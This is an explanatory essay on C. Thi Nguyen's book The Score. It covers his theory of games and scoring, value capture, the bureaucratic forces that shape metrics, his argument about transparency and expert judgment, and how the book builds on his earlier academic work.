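# C. Thi Nguyen's The Score: its argument about games and metrics, and its reception

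## What is The Score about, and why does it begin with games?

*The Score* is a book for general readers by C. Thi Nguyen, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Utah. It is about scoring systems, which are social procedures that turn a performance into a single official verdict, usually a number, such as the points in a board game or a student's grade average. Penguin Press published it in the United States on January 13, 2026, with the subtitle *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*. Allen Lane published it in Britain, with "Someone" instead of "Somebody" in the subtitle.

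Nguyen starts by asking why mechanical scoring brings people joy and a sense of freedom in games, while scoring that looks much the same drains the life out of activities in schools, workplaces and public institutions. He calls the institutional kind metrics, which are standard measures that an institution uses to track and compare success, such as a graduation rate.

His answer has two parts, roughly one for each half of the book. In the first half, the difference seems to be one of attitude. People can treat a scoring system playfully, trying it, changing it and dropping it when it stops being useful to them, or they can let it determine what they want. In the second half, Nguyen argues that telling people to be more playful mostly doesn't work, because metrics and the institutions behind them make a playful attitude very hard to keep up.

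The Score begins with games because scoring works well in them. Nguyen has spent much of his life happily chasing numbers, so he can't simply complain about them. He has to explain what a score does for a player before he can explain what goes wrong outside games.

Nguyen went to graduate school at UCLA because he loved big questions, such as the meaning of life and whether beauty is real. There he encountered two prestige rankings, one of philosophy departments and one of journals, and spent years writing small technical articles to move up them. This is an example of what he calls value capture, in which a simplified, institutional version of a person's values replaces the original. In Prospect's interview *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), he recalls deciding to quit, then trying philosophy one last time by writing about games. At conferences, most of the audience would leave before his talks. The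 work became an academic book, *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). In his first job as a professor, he was also the "learning outcomes liaison", who gathered numbers on student success for the administration, and he had started writing about why those numbers didn't measure what was important. He now had one theory in which simple scores were essential to what made games good and another in which they destroyed what mattered.

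### Unnecessary obstacles

The theory of games begins with Bernard Suits, the philosopher who wrote *The Grasshopper* (1978). Suits's short definition is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full version, which Reiland sets out in *Squid games and the lusory attitude*, has three conditions:

- The player tries to bring about some specific state of affairs, such as a ball being in a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal.
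- The player uses only the means that the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient means in favor of less efficient ones. These are the constitutive rules. In golf, nobody may carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits calls this the lusory attitude.

Nguyen's favorite illustration, in the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, is the marathon. Someone who only wanted to be at the finish line would take a bicycle or a car. Marathon runners cover a long, roundabout course on foot, so they must value something about the running, not just being at the finish line. Players still try to be efficient within a game's limits. Basketball players accept dribbling, opponents and a ban on stepladders, and then score as efficiently as they can.

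This can look silly from outside. In *Ezra Klein Interviews C. Thi Nguyen* (2022), Nguyen describes struggling up the hard face of a ten-foot boulder while a child strolls up the back, looks down and points out the easy way. The child assumes that the point of climbing is to be on top of the rock. Suits's definition shows why that is mistaken, but leaves open what makes climbing valuable. Nguyen thinks there are many possible answers, such as fun, absorption, relaxation and meditation, and credits Suits with teaching him to look for them in the activity rather than its product.

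### Trying to win when winning doesn't matter

Suits's definition fits two different kinds of player. An Olympic runner who wants the gold medal above everything still accepts the obstacles, because only someone who runs the race can win it. Nguyen calls this achievement play, which means playing because one values winning itself. In striving play, a person takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle and has no lasting concern for the win. This reverses the usual order, in which people struggle in order to get something they want.

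In *The games we want to be playing*, a book-club essay on the opening chapters, Henderson describes achievement players as people who don't seem to have much fun and who turn down games they might lose. That may be true of the players he knows, but it isn't part of the definition. Someone can value winning for itself and also enjoy playing.

This distinction is easier to keep in mind alongside another, which Nguyen learned from his graduate adviser, Barbara Herman. The goal is what a player aims at within the game, and the purpose is the reason for playing. When Herman has friends over for cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun. The goal and purpose are the same for an achievement player but different for a striving player, who, oddly, still can't ignore the goal.

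Nguyen uses the example of charades, which most people play to break the ice and be silly. If they lose but everyone has a good time, they go home content. But a player who doesn't try to win will have a dull evening, because the fun comes from really wanting the others to guess the phrase, and from the frustration when they don't and the relief when they do. So the player has to develop a sincere desire to win, keep it through the round, and then let it go.

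Fun, like sleep, tends to elude people who pursue it directly. *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a reader's set of notes on the book, uses the philosophical term "self-effacing end" for something a person can achieve only by pursuing something else. In the New Yorker essay *Is Life a Game?*, Joshua Rothman (2026) retells a story from the book that shows what happens when a player forgets this. A friend of Nguyen's was losing a very long game of Monopoly to his ten-year-old son when he discovered that the boy was sneaking money back to him. The boy was enjoying his triumph so much that he wanted it to last. Rothman concludes that the struggle can be the purpose but can't be the goal.

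### What the points do

If players can take up a desire for an evening, somebody has to specify what they will want. Nguyen cites Reiner Knizia, the German designer of hundreds of board games, who said in a lecture that the scoring system was his most important tool because it sets the players' motivations. The Portuguese site Abre o Jogo, in *Reiner Knizia* (2014), reposted a listener's notes on a Knizia lecture from 2008. They record a slightly milder claim, that a good scoring system is "essential" because it drives how players behave, and give his game *Ingenious* as an example. Players build lines of colored tiles and keep a separate score for each of six colors, but only their lowest score counts at the end. Piling up points in red is therefore useless to someone who has neglected blue. Players start to care about balance and worry about their weakest color, without a rule that requires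 it.

Nguyen's main example is a card game called *The Mind*. The deck has cards numbered 1 to 100. Each player gets one card at level one, two at level two, and so on. The players work as a team to play all their cards in order from lowest to highest. They may not talk, signal, grunt or gesture. Four players win by beating level eight, where they must play 32 cards in order.

At level eight, each of the four players knows the order of their own eight cards, but the four hands can interleave in about 10^17 ways, and only one is right. The players can only use timing to find it. Someone holding the 4 should play almost at once and someone holding the 60 should wait, so if everybody waits in proportion to the number on their next card, the cards will come out in order. But nobody has said how long a unit of waiting is. At level one, the four cards are about 20 apart on average, so a rough sense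 of tempo is enough. At level eight the average gap is about three, and the players need something very close to a common clock.

Nguyen writes that good groups play long, precise sequences in lockstep and begin to feel as if they could touch the inside of each other's minds. The designer only banned communication and told players to play their cards in sequence, without mentioning timing or telepathy. Because the players urgently need to coordinate but can't use any of the ordinary ways, they attend to timing, the one channel left, and the feeling comes from that attention. Designers can't give players a state of mind directly, but they can design a game so that trying to win leads to it.

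Points also give players what Nguyen calls value clarity: they know exactly what counts as success and how well they have done. He contrasts this with an evening at home. His son has been miserable about math all day, has finally cheered up over a new anime, and is now bouncing off the walls two hours past bedtime. Nguyen has no idea whether he is being a good parent, an indulgent one, or one who fosters creativity. He also doesn't know how to weigh an hour of reading to his child against an hour of lifting weights. Games suspend such questions for a while, and for all the players at once. In pickup basketball, a player can steal the ball from a best friend on the other team and pass to a disliked teammate who is open, and nobody has to explain why.

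### The climbing grades

The book opens with rock climbing. Nguyen was overworked, anxious and full of self-loathing when a friend told him to try climbing, which he thought of as a sport for thrill-seeking bros. In the university gym, he kept falling off at the same move until another climber told him to kick his leg out to the right as a counterbalance. When he did, his body floated up to the next hold, and he felt, perhaps for the first time in his life, that he was moving elegantly.

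Climbers agree on a difficulty grade for every established climb, and most treat the hardest grade they can manage as a score. A couple of years after he started climbing, Nguyen was at Joshua Tree National Park, trying to reach his next grade. The more he wanted it, the uglier his climbing got. His friend Sherwood would reach the top of a route, call the ascent "pretty ugly" and repeat it until it felt beautiful. Seeing Nguyen flail, Sherwood told him to "savor the movement". (Prospect misquotes this as "savor the moment", which turns a remark about climbing into general advice about mindfulness. Kirkus Reviews quotes it correctly in its review of *The Score*.) The remark stuck with Nguyen for months, and he began to pay attention to small adjustments of balance and to dream about how they felt.

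Nguyen says he could not have found the pleasure of moving well without climbing grades. A person would otherwise have no reason to climb one particular line of tiny holds, or to look for a harder one next month. Pursuing the next grade made him refine how he moved, and only then did he notice that he loved it. In *The Philosopher of Games*, an interview with Jared Henderson, he compares this with yoga. People don't notice when their minds wander in seated meditation, because their minds have wandered, but in a hard yoga pose their bodies wobble, so they notice.

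The grades stopped helping after a few years. Nguyen wasn't naturally athletic and had no time to train hard, so he got stuck. Chasing the next grade now meant mostly failing on very hard climbs, which became tedious. He then changed the goal. He picked moderately difficult climbs that would push him into new kinds of movement, and he counted a climb as finished only when he could do it smoothly, not when he first reached the top. Rothman writes that Nguyen stopped chasing higher scores and focused on enjoying the climb. This is true, but it omits that Nguyen still had a demanding standard of success and could fail to meet it, which is the step that matters for the theory. By his own description, he had become a game designer, adjusting what counted as winning to suit his purpose.

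Nicole, one of the people who taught Nguyen to fly-fish, did this too. She felt bad about bothering the trout, so she sometimes cut the hook off her fly and counted a bite as a success.

### Why it is fairly safe to borrow a desire

Letting a stranger decide what one will want for the next two hours can be unnerving. In *Quake III Arena*, a shooting game, players score by killing each other, and Nguyen cheerfully admits that he becomes a psychopath for the length of a match.

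Game scores are as crude as the metrics university administrators use, so subtlety doesn't explain why they are harmless. A game might award one point per cow and two per gold piece. On the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast, Nguyen settles on the difference that people can stop playing a game, an answer he warns will sound dumb. They can also choose which game to start, switch from poker to chess, or agree on house rules. Players therefore control whether they keep wanting what the designer has made them want during the game.

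The desire is also designed to be disposable. Camp, discussing Nguyen's academic work, quotes his account of disposable ends, which a person can drop without serious damage to their lasting values or their sense of who they are. The results of a game also stay within it. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode on the book, connects this with the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga's "magic circle", a boundary that separates what people do in play from its ordinary meaning. Friends can lie and scheme during a game because the points are worth nothing outside it. Nor can the points misrepresent anything in the world, the way a grade average can misrepresent what a student has learned.

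The freedom to choose seems to be the most important of these protections. Nguyen sees nothing wrong with someone devoting their life to one game they love, so long as they chose it. But the freedom to leave doesn't always protect players. Nguyen lost months to the strategy game *Civilization*, possibly the only game he truly regrets playing. And some players don't have that freedom. A teenager whose only way out of poverty is basketball plays with the same rules and hoop as in any pickup game, but walking away from the score would mean giving up that way out.

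## How do metrics come to replace what people care about?

Few people can drop a grade average or a sales target the way they can drop a board game. But the rankings that took over Nguyen's early career should have been easy to ignore. He describes them as two websites, each compiled by a small group of professionals from annual surveys. The rankings had no official authority, and he didn't trust the people involved. Still, most philosophers watched them closely and knew exactly where they stood.

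Nguyen took the term value capture from "regulatory capture", in which officials who are supposed to police an industry start to identify with it. He breaks value capture into three steps:

- A person has values that are rich and subtle, or still developing.
- They enter a social setting, usually an institution, that offers them a simplified and often quantified version of those values.
- The simplified version takes over.

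Before Nguyen knew about the rankings, he wanted respect only from the philosophers he thought were cool. The rankings measured a simpler kind of respect, the average opinion of the whole profession, and he came to care about that instead.

The third step takes more than paying attention to a number. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) imagines buying a Fitbit because too much time at a laptop has left him feeling clumsy and broken. If he stops after a few months to ask whether he feels better, and is willing to give up counting steps if he doesn't, the step count is just a handy stand-in for health. But John and Shelley, Fitbit users who were friends of one of his relatives, refused to go to the opera on a long European vacation because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners when they were behind on their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered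 more than art or friendship.

People can also continue to state the same values but stop applying them. An academic may sincerely say they care about truth and wisdom, but judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Nguyen calls this application capture. It must be hard to notice in oneself, because the person would describe their values the same way as before.

People can learn a value from somebody else and then adapt it to suit themselves. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, and he then worked out for himself what thrilled him in it. It would have been value capture if he had kept her version unchanged.

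### The Gap and Goodhart's law

Nguyen calls the difference between what a system measures and what matters the Gap, and his main example is Twitter. A Like is a single bit of information, so someone who chuckled for a second and someone who was deeply shaken each add one to the count. A reader who dislikes a post might keep thinking about it and change their mind a week later, but they probably won't go back to find it and press Like. The count therefore favors posts that please people immediately. After going viral a few times, Nguyen began searching his thoughts for ones that would do well on Twitter, and cared less about whether they were true.

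Value capture resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. But Goodhart's law is about a measure that stops tracking what people care about, while in value capture what they care about changes.

Goodhart's law and value capture can each occur without the other. Nguyen tells a story about policing in New York that he admits he learned from the television drama *The Wire*. The city began counting arrests and closed cases, and at first the clear numbers exposed corruption and bias. Then the police learned to raise the closure rate by discouraging people from reporting crimes and by writing speeding tickets, which count as cases opened and closed at once. An officer who does this while thinking it disgraceful illustrates Goodhart's law but still has their own idea of good policing. Value capture would mean the officer had come to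 believe that good policing was a high closure rate. It can also happen when the measure works perfectly; John and Shelley's Fitbits, for example, may have counted every step correctly.

### The Four Horsemen of Bureaucracy

Nguyen thinks the Gap comes from more than bad luck or bad design. He names four forces that shape metrics, the Four Horsemen of Bureaucracy. Reactor's *Gaming, Metrics, and The Value of Ignoring Recipes* (2026) describes each as offering a gift in return for a sacrifice.

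Making information understandable across a whole country or institution removes local nuance. Nguyen writes long comments on his students' essays. He tells Mounk in *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything* that a business school professor wouldn't easily understand these comments and nobody could average them, because each one addresses what mattered in that essay. But everybody understands a grade of B, and a computer can average thousands of grades. Nguyen takes this point from the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that numbers are useful to distant strangers because somebody has removed the context.

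Rules are procedures that anyone can follow in the same way, which makes them more consistent than judgment but less adaptable. In *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, Henderson gives the example of counting the adults in a room. Someone using their judgment might count a mature 16-year-old as an adult and her 18-year-old brother as a child, but another person might disagree. If they both use the rule that adulthood starts at 18, they will get the same answer, though it will be wrong about both siblings.

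Replaceable Parts make people and things interchangeable but lose what is particular about each. Standard grades let a student move from one college to another and let an employer compare applicants from both. But Nguyen would give a nursing student and a future lawyer very different advice about the same essay, and a grade leaves out that advice.

Control lets a central office coordinate many people, but those people give up some autonomy. An admissions officer can sort every applicant by grade average and discard everyone below a cutoff, and the teachers who wrote comments about those applicants have no say.

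Together, these forces favor whatever strangers can count in the same way. When skateboarding became a professional sport, competitions began to emphasize the height of a jump and the number of spins over flow and grace. Judges can agree on height without special insight. Nguyen points out that they had changed what they were judging rather than found a better way to measure how good a trick was.

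Nguyen lists cutting carbon emissions, reducing poverty and raising vaccination rates as goals that metrics capture well. Health is harder to capture. He tells Mounk about the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that what counts as healthy depends on what a person wants to do. An Olympian needs a knee that will perform at its maximum for four years, while someone else wants to walk without pain for the rest of their life. Measuring the knees more accurately wouldn't settle which is healthier.

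Games have strict rules too, so strict rules can't be the whole problem. In Nguyen's comparison, as Martin (2026) describes it in *Book Review*, games and metrics share Rules and partly share Replaceable Parts, but games tend to keep Scale and Control from setting the central purpose of play. If one person plays Mario in the ordinary way and another races through it, nobody has to decide whether 100 points for the first is better than 10 for the second. Either player can change the goal without spoiling the other's game. An institution can't allow this, because if every department adjusted the metric to suit itself, administrators could no longer use it to compare them.

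### A better course with a lower score

At the university where Nguyen first worked as a professor, administrators defined "student success" as a weighted average of graduation rate and graduation speed. His department had to use this definition to justify a new hire or a budget item.

Suppose the two parts have equal weight, and speed means the share of graduates who finish on time. All the figures in this example are invented. A department replaces the multiple-choice exam in a required course with a series of essays, which students must rewrite until their arguments are sound. The students learn much more, but six who would have graduated on time need an extra semester, and two others drop out.

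| For every 100 students who enroll | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average on a test of reasoning, out of 100 | 55 | 70 |
| Students who graduate | 80 | 78 |
| Students who graduate on time | 60 | 52 |
| Share of graduates who finish on time | 75% | 66.7% |
| "Student success" score | 77.5 | 72.3 |

The score falls by about five points because learning isn't in the formula. The department could raise it again by making the course easier.

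Two students dropped out and six paid for another semester, and somebody could reasonably think those losses were too great. In the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast, Nguyen agrees that graduation speed tracks something of value. He objects to treating it as the definition of success, because then nobody can ask whether the extra learning was worth the extra semester.

### Law schools and trafficking convictions

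Nguyen's favorite evidence is *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings changed American law schools. They drew on more than 200 interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, and on online discussions among applicants. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law and some on serving their local communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Afterward, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. A school that stuck to an unusual mission fell in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants.

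Many schools also encouraged people with little chance of admission to apply, so that they could reject more applicants and lower their acceptance rates. For years, the official ranking formula gave the acceptance rate only about 2.5 percent of the weight, compared with 40 percent for surveys of reputation. Schools must have been watching the rankings very closely to go to this much trouble over such a small factor.

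Nguyen acknowledges that the schools may only have been responding to incentives, since a dean can hate the rankings and still need the donations. He thinks the students are the clear case of value capture, because most seemed to care about rank directly. But employers care about rank too, so a student who wants a good job has a reason to care about it. Stronger evidence would be a student who wants to be an immigration activist, finds a slightly lower-ranked school that teaches exactly that, and still chooses the higher-ranked one. Interviews and online discussions can turn up such students, but can't easily show how common they are.

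The other case comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's ethnographic study of global indicators, including the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking. As Nguyen tells it, the report measures success by convictions and so rewards policing over reducing poverty. Martin quotes his explanation that less poverty means less sex trafficking, which leaves fewer traffickers to convict. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could therefore look worse in the report.

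This oversimplifies the official method. The law behind the report, the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, also directs the department to consider how governments protect victims and prevent trafficking, so convictions are only part of the rating. A weaker version of Nguyen's point still holds. The ratings measure a government's efforts, not how much trafficking there is, so a country where trafficking has shrunk for other reasons may get little credit. The case is also better evidence for the Gap than for value capture, because the United States can withhold some kinds of aid from countries with the lowest rating, which is reason enough for a government to care about its rating.

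### Does clarity work without rewards?

Nguyen's boldest claim is that people are drawn to clear metrics even when following them brings no reward or does harm. The philosophy rankings are a poor test of this because they do offer a reward. As Nguyen says, they confer status, though only because so many philosophers already believe in them. Weight loss and social media look like better tests.

Nguyen began dieting so that his joints would hurt less. At some point he stopped caring how his back and joints felt, and cared only about lowering the number on the scale. The Gap can't explain this by itself. He could have reminded himself that weight was a stand-in for feeling healthier, noticed that it wasn't working and stopped. He didn't, because he had slowly forgotten what he originally wanted.

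But losing weight does bring rewards, since people praise it and often treat fat people badly. Nguyen also describes a student with anorexia who was obsessed with her body mass index, but anorexia is an illness with causes far beyond the clarity of a number. Likes on social media may do nothing for someone's career, but each one is a bit of approval from another person, and Nguyen describes a "delicious, feverish high" as his numbers soared. Approval that arrives unpredictably is also well known to build habits.

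A clearer example, which Nguyen also takes from Merry, is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about moving up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may, however, only have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

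These cases show that people will chase a metric even when it brings no pay or promotion, but not whether they do so because the metric is clear or because of approval, habit or shame. To find out, a researcher would have to give people the same approval with and without a number, and see whose aims changed.

There are some reasons to expect clarity to make a difference. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe claims that are easy to process, such as those in a legible font, and Nguyen suggests that the same effect makes numbers convincing, because they are so familiar. Metrics also make people easy for others to understand. When he tells other adults at a dinner party that he spends his free time yo-yoing, they give him odd looks, but they would understand in seconds if he were trying to beat a record. But people enjoy being understood, so this part of his explanation depends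 on a reward after all.

### The compromiser and the captured

Some people work with metrics without ending up like John and Shelley. The notes in *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen* describe a compromiser, who speaks the language of metrics to get things done but keeps the metrics separate from their own values. A captured person doesn't keep the two separate and wants what the metric measures.

A university's values can change without anybody changing their mind. Two department heads might both have the essay course from the example above. The compromiser keeps it, accepts the lower score and writes a report explaining why. The captured head cancels it and sincerely believes that the teaching has improved. If the university gives new posts to departments with high scores, the captured head's department grows. If it also promotes heads for high scores, the captured head becomes a dean and sets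 targets for everybody else.

How far metrics replace people's own values depends on how much people lose by trying to balance the two. Someone who can keep their own values and still score just as well is at no disadvantage, nor is someone whose employer looks beyond the score. Keeping values separate from metrics also takes constant effort, and a person who talks about nothing but graduation rates all day may start to believe in them. To maintain that separation himself, Nguyen reports his citation rates to administrators but treats them as mere information, laughs at them, or occasionally tries to lower them just to see what happens.

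### What does Nguyen recommend?

In *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, Henderson lists three responses Nguyen considers. One is to build better metrics, but people at a distance would still have to understand them, so they would lead to value capture again. Another is to give up metrics and the large institutions that depend on them. Nguyen rejects this partly because he has chronic health conditions and needs those institutions. He prefers the third, what he calls value federalism, which uses large-scale metrics for problems that need wide coordination, such as carbon emissions, and lets people and communities work out their own values elsewhere. Somebody would still have to decide which problems need wide coordination, and many people would include education.

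Nguyen advises individuals to choose and adjust their own scoring systems. In Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, he worries that people stop doing this and let large institutions do it for them. His ideal case comes from Connor, a caller in Science Friday's *We’re All Being Played By Metrics* (2026). After one of his dogs died, Connor began hiking the Appalachian Trail with the other, set a target of 300 miles for the year and became obsessed with his spreadsheet. The score got him to do more of something he loved and brought him closer to his dog. Nguyen says boredom and despair are signs that a score is having the opposite effect.

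According to Midbrow's *Philosopher Gets Ahead of the Game*, Nguyen removed grades from his introductory courses, and attendance dwindled. Students who were sure of an A had good reason to spend their time on courses that still graded them. In his technology and design ethics class, he had the students design the grading system democratically, and he was delighted with their arguments about what education is for. These are one teacher's reports about different courses, but they fit his theory that dropping a score alone puts people at a disadvantage while everyone else keeps theirs, but adjusting one together can work.

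Nguyen calls the yo-yo the test case. Someone who really believes that the value of play is in the activity should be able to accept a grown man practicing string tricks. He tells Prospect that he opened the book with rock climbing because people think it is cool, and left the yo-yo for the end, where he expects readers to think he is an idiot. Nguyen himself found yo-yoing hard to take seriously until he came to love the strange shapes he could make with the string. Scores affect yo-yoing too. Henderson mentions that it became much more technical as its competition scene grew.

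The book offers a choice of two endings. "The Cynical Sad One" is a fable in which people learn to cooperate, and find it easier to build a shared language for tools than for private pleasures. Over time they forget what the tools were for, and lump together whatever they can no longer explain as "play". In "The One with a Little Measure of Hope", meaning depends on the details of each person's life, and games let people find it by experimenting. Nguyen refuses to say what the meaning of life is, because giving everyone a single answer would be "the ultimate hypocrisy" in a book like this one.

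In his subtitle, Nguyen promises to help people stop playing somebody else's game, but someone who ignores their performance targets at work gets fired. Martin quotes him as writing of this problem, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

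## What does the book add to Nguyen's academic work?

Nguyen had already published most of the main ideas in *The Score* in an academic book and a series of articles. The academic book, *Games: Agency as Art*, won a prize from the American Philosophical Association and, according to the introduction to Nguyen's guest post *Beyond Argument*, sold about ten times as well as most philosophy books of its kind. It argues that games are an art form whose medium is agency, because designers shape both what players can do and what they want. The first half of *The Score* rests on this theory.

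Much of the rest comes from shorter pieces:

- In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), Nguyen argues that Likes and follower counts make conversation more exciting by giving people a simpler goal than the ones they came with. The opening chapter of *The Score* has a short version of this.
- In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), he argues that people take a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have looked into something enough. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get them to stop asking questions. In the book, this helps explain why people accept metrics that make them miserable.
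- In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), he argues that making experts justify themselves to the public can make them worse at their work. He turned this article into the book's chapter on transparency.
- In *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that large datasets leave out whatever depends on context. His comparison of grades with written comments appears there.
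- *Value Capture* has the three-step definition that he uses in the book, in more careful wording.

### From gamification to bureaucracy

In 2021, Nguyen mainly criticized gamification, which means adding points, badges and rankings to activities that aren't games. The game designer Jane McGonigal had argued that this could take the drudgery out of ordinary life. Players will happily kill the same easy monsters for hours to earn points, so points might also make people happy to do chores. Nguyen replied that points motivate people by giving an activity a simpler goal, which changes the activity. Disney, for example, ranked its hospitality workers by speed. Productivity rose, but so did the injury rate, and workers who hated the system said they couldn't help being motivated by it. Nguyen allowed that gamification might be fine when the goal is already simple, as it may be in learning a language.

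The word "gamification" rarely appears in *The Score*. Nguyen tells *Prospect* that he set out to explain the effects of algorithms and gamification over the past 20 years, but came to see them as the latest step in a 400-year effort to turn human life into data, with gamification "just one head of the hydra". This broader subject suits his examples better, since nobody designed grade averages or the philosophy rankings to be fun.

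Nguyen credits the change to his reading in science and technology studies, where historians and social scientists examine how people produce knowledge. The change was gradual, since he was already relying on this work in his 2022 article.

Theodore Porter's history of quantification, *Trust in Numbers* (1995), describes the hide, an old English measure of land. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. Hides were good for dividing land fairly, but only someone who knew the local soil, fish and game could say how big one was. As governments centralized, they switched to acres, which a distant official could check.

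Porter also shows that officials may adopt numbers to protect themselves. The US Army Corps of Engineers worked for over a century without cost-benefit analysis, weighing different values in words. It adopted the method after members of Congress repeatedly accused it of favoring particular states, because the engineers needed a justification that a suspicious outsider could check.

Lorraine Daston, a historian of science, adds that older rules often left room for judgment. Over the last few centuries, explicit step-by-step rules took over, at first because they let employers replace skilled specialists with cheaper workers. She argues that such rules work well only when circumstances don't change much. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), argues that large institutions can act only on what they have put into a standard form. Nguyen stresses that this applies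 to corporations as well as governments, and that a fully socialist bureaucracy could capture people's values too.

Daston's history is close to what Nguyen calls Rules and Replaceable Parts, two of his Four Horsemen, while Porter and Scott mostly explain the other two, Scale and Control. Together they give him an explanation that doesn't require malice or an incompetent designer. But they also make the problem harder to solve, because a hospital system can't run without standard records and so can't drop them the way a company can take down a leaderboard.

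Even those records reflect somebody's interests. In *The Limits of Data*, Nguyen takes an example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied the international classification that countries use to record causes of death. The classification had separate categories for falling from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in nature, it had only "cliff" and "other", so a health department could not have used it to count deaths from falling out of trees.

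### Netflix hours and good art

A few years before ChatGPT, Nguyen met some computer scientists who were building an AI to make good art. One team counted the AI's output as successful when it resembled the Netflix shows people watched for the most hours. Nguyen objected that the team was training the AI to make addictive shows. They answered that they would use a better dataset for good art if he could show them one.

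Nguyen also tells this story in *The Limits of Data*, where he doubts that anyone will ever have such a dataset. There he cites the AI ethicists Sina Fazelpour and David Danks on algorithms that predict student success. Administrators set the targets, such as graduation and dropout rates, and left out things students might care about, such as mental health. Nguyen worries that people who use these systems will forget that somebody chose the targets.

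Nguyen is now working on AI ethics at the University of Utah. The university's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) describes his fellowship in its responsible AI initiative, which includes plans for a joint computing and philosophy course and an AI ethics certificate. The university's September 2026 announcement of an interdisciplinary class on AI ethics names Nguyen and Jeff Phillips.

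### How outsiders change what experts do

The Army Corps adopted a cruder method because outsiders didn't trust the Corps. Nguyen's argument about transparency generalizes from cases like this. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's claim, in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that people may "massage the truth" when they know their words will become public. Head teachers, for instance, write bland references. Nguyen thinks O'Neill underestimated the harm, because experts may change what they do as well as what they say.

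Experts often have reasons that only other experts can assess. A skilled pediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs urgent attention, but may not be able to explain how she knows. If she has to justify every decision to people without her training, she is under pressure to find other reasons or make different decisions.

His main example is the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that funds the arts. Members of Congress suspected it of favoritism and complained that plays it had funded sold few tickets. The agency could have defended a play as daring or original. But a politician who doesn't know much about theater can't tell an honest judgment of that kind from a favor to an old friend, while anyone can check ticket sales.

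Nguyen describes three ways experts can respond to this kind of pressure:

- **Deception:** They act on their real reasons and invent others for the record. A doctor follows her instincts and then fills in the form to fit the official criteria.
- **Limitation:** They rule out anything they can't justify in public. The arts agency considers only plays that will sell reasonably well, but still picks the best of those.
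- **Guidance:** They use the public measure to choose. The agency picks plays because they will sell. If it does this only to protect its budget, it can still weigh sales against quality. If it comes to see sales as the aim, this is value capture.

Whether experts lie or change their decisions depends partly on how well outsiders can check. The doctor can fudge her own paperwork, but the arts agency can't do the same with box-office receipts. Stricter checks therefore make lying harder, but they also push honest experts toward changing their decisions.

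Nguyen agrees that judging experts by their results and leaving their methods alone is a workable compromise for bridges, because anyone can see whether a bridge has fallen down. In many fields, though, non-experts may not know enough to choose the right results to count. For years, Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, relied heavily on how little a charity spent on overhead. A clean-water charity could therefore improve its rating by handing out purification machines, but hurt it by hiring an expert on waterborne bacteria.

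Expert regulators would understand the work better, but then the public would have to decide whether to trust the regulators. Nguyen finds an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher more promising. People can see that airplanes stay up, so they have reason to trust aeronautical engineers. The engineers can vouch for materials scientists, who can vouch for physicists. This helps with the sciences, but the arts have no obvious equivalent of the airplane.

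Some reasons depend on shared experience rather than training. Nguyen saw an LGBTQ+ support program at a university ask for spaces reserved for LGBTQ+ students. The administrators understood the request but gave more weight to the worry that it was discriminatory. The university had staffed the program with people who knew what the harassment LGBTQ+ students face was like, then made them justify themselves to people who mostly lacked that knowledge.

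Nguyen still thinks transparency is necessary. Philosophy departments used to hire largely on intuition about who was "good at philosophy", which helped keep the field dominated by white men, and it took plain numbers to expose this. He concludes that trust lets experts use all their skill but also lets them be corrupt or biased, while transparency limits both the harm and the good they can do. He would use public transparency as an occasional check rather than a constant one.

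The 2022 article already reached this conclusion, and it draws finer distinctions than Nguyen does in his interview with Prospect, where he says that going far toward either transparency or trust always has a downside. In the article, the downside of transparency depends on the field. It is small for bridges, and also when doctors answer to patients about what the patients want from treatment, because patients know that best. Nguyen thinks scrutiny is especially justified for COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, because its developers had to choose between ideas of fairness and aren't experts on the subject.

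One problem with his compromise is that outsiders may not know when an occasional check is due if they can't tell corruption from subtle expertise. The hiring example suggests a partial answer. The share of women in a department is far too crude a measure for deciding whom to hire, but it may be good enough to show that somebody should look more closely.

### What joins the two theories

Nguyen presents *The Score* as bringing together a theory of games and a theory of metrics, but he had already connected them in *Games: Agency as Art*, which discusses gamification and value capture. By 2021, he had also briefly answered the main question of *The Score* by arguing that games have made-up goals that players keep apart from the rest of life, while Twitter's points replace goals that people already had.

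The opening chapter of *The Score* extends the argument about transparency to games. Nguyen writes that metrics trap people because everybody can understand them, whereas the joy of games is often "private and opaque to others", which leaves players free. Unlike an arts agency that has to explain a play to Congress, a climber doesn't have to explain to anybody why a move felt beautiful. This seems to be the book's main theoretical addition.

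The players themselves still need the clarity of a score. The trouble comes when people outside the activity need to understand it too.

### What the stories add and leave out

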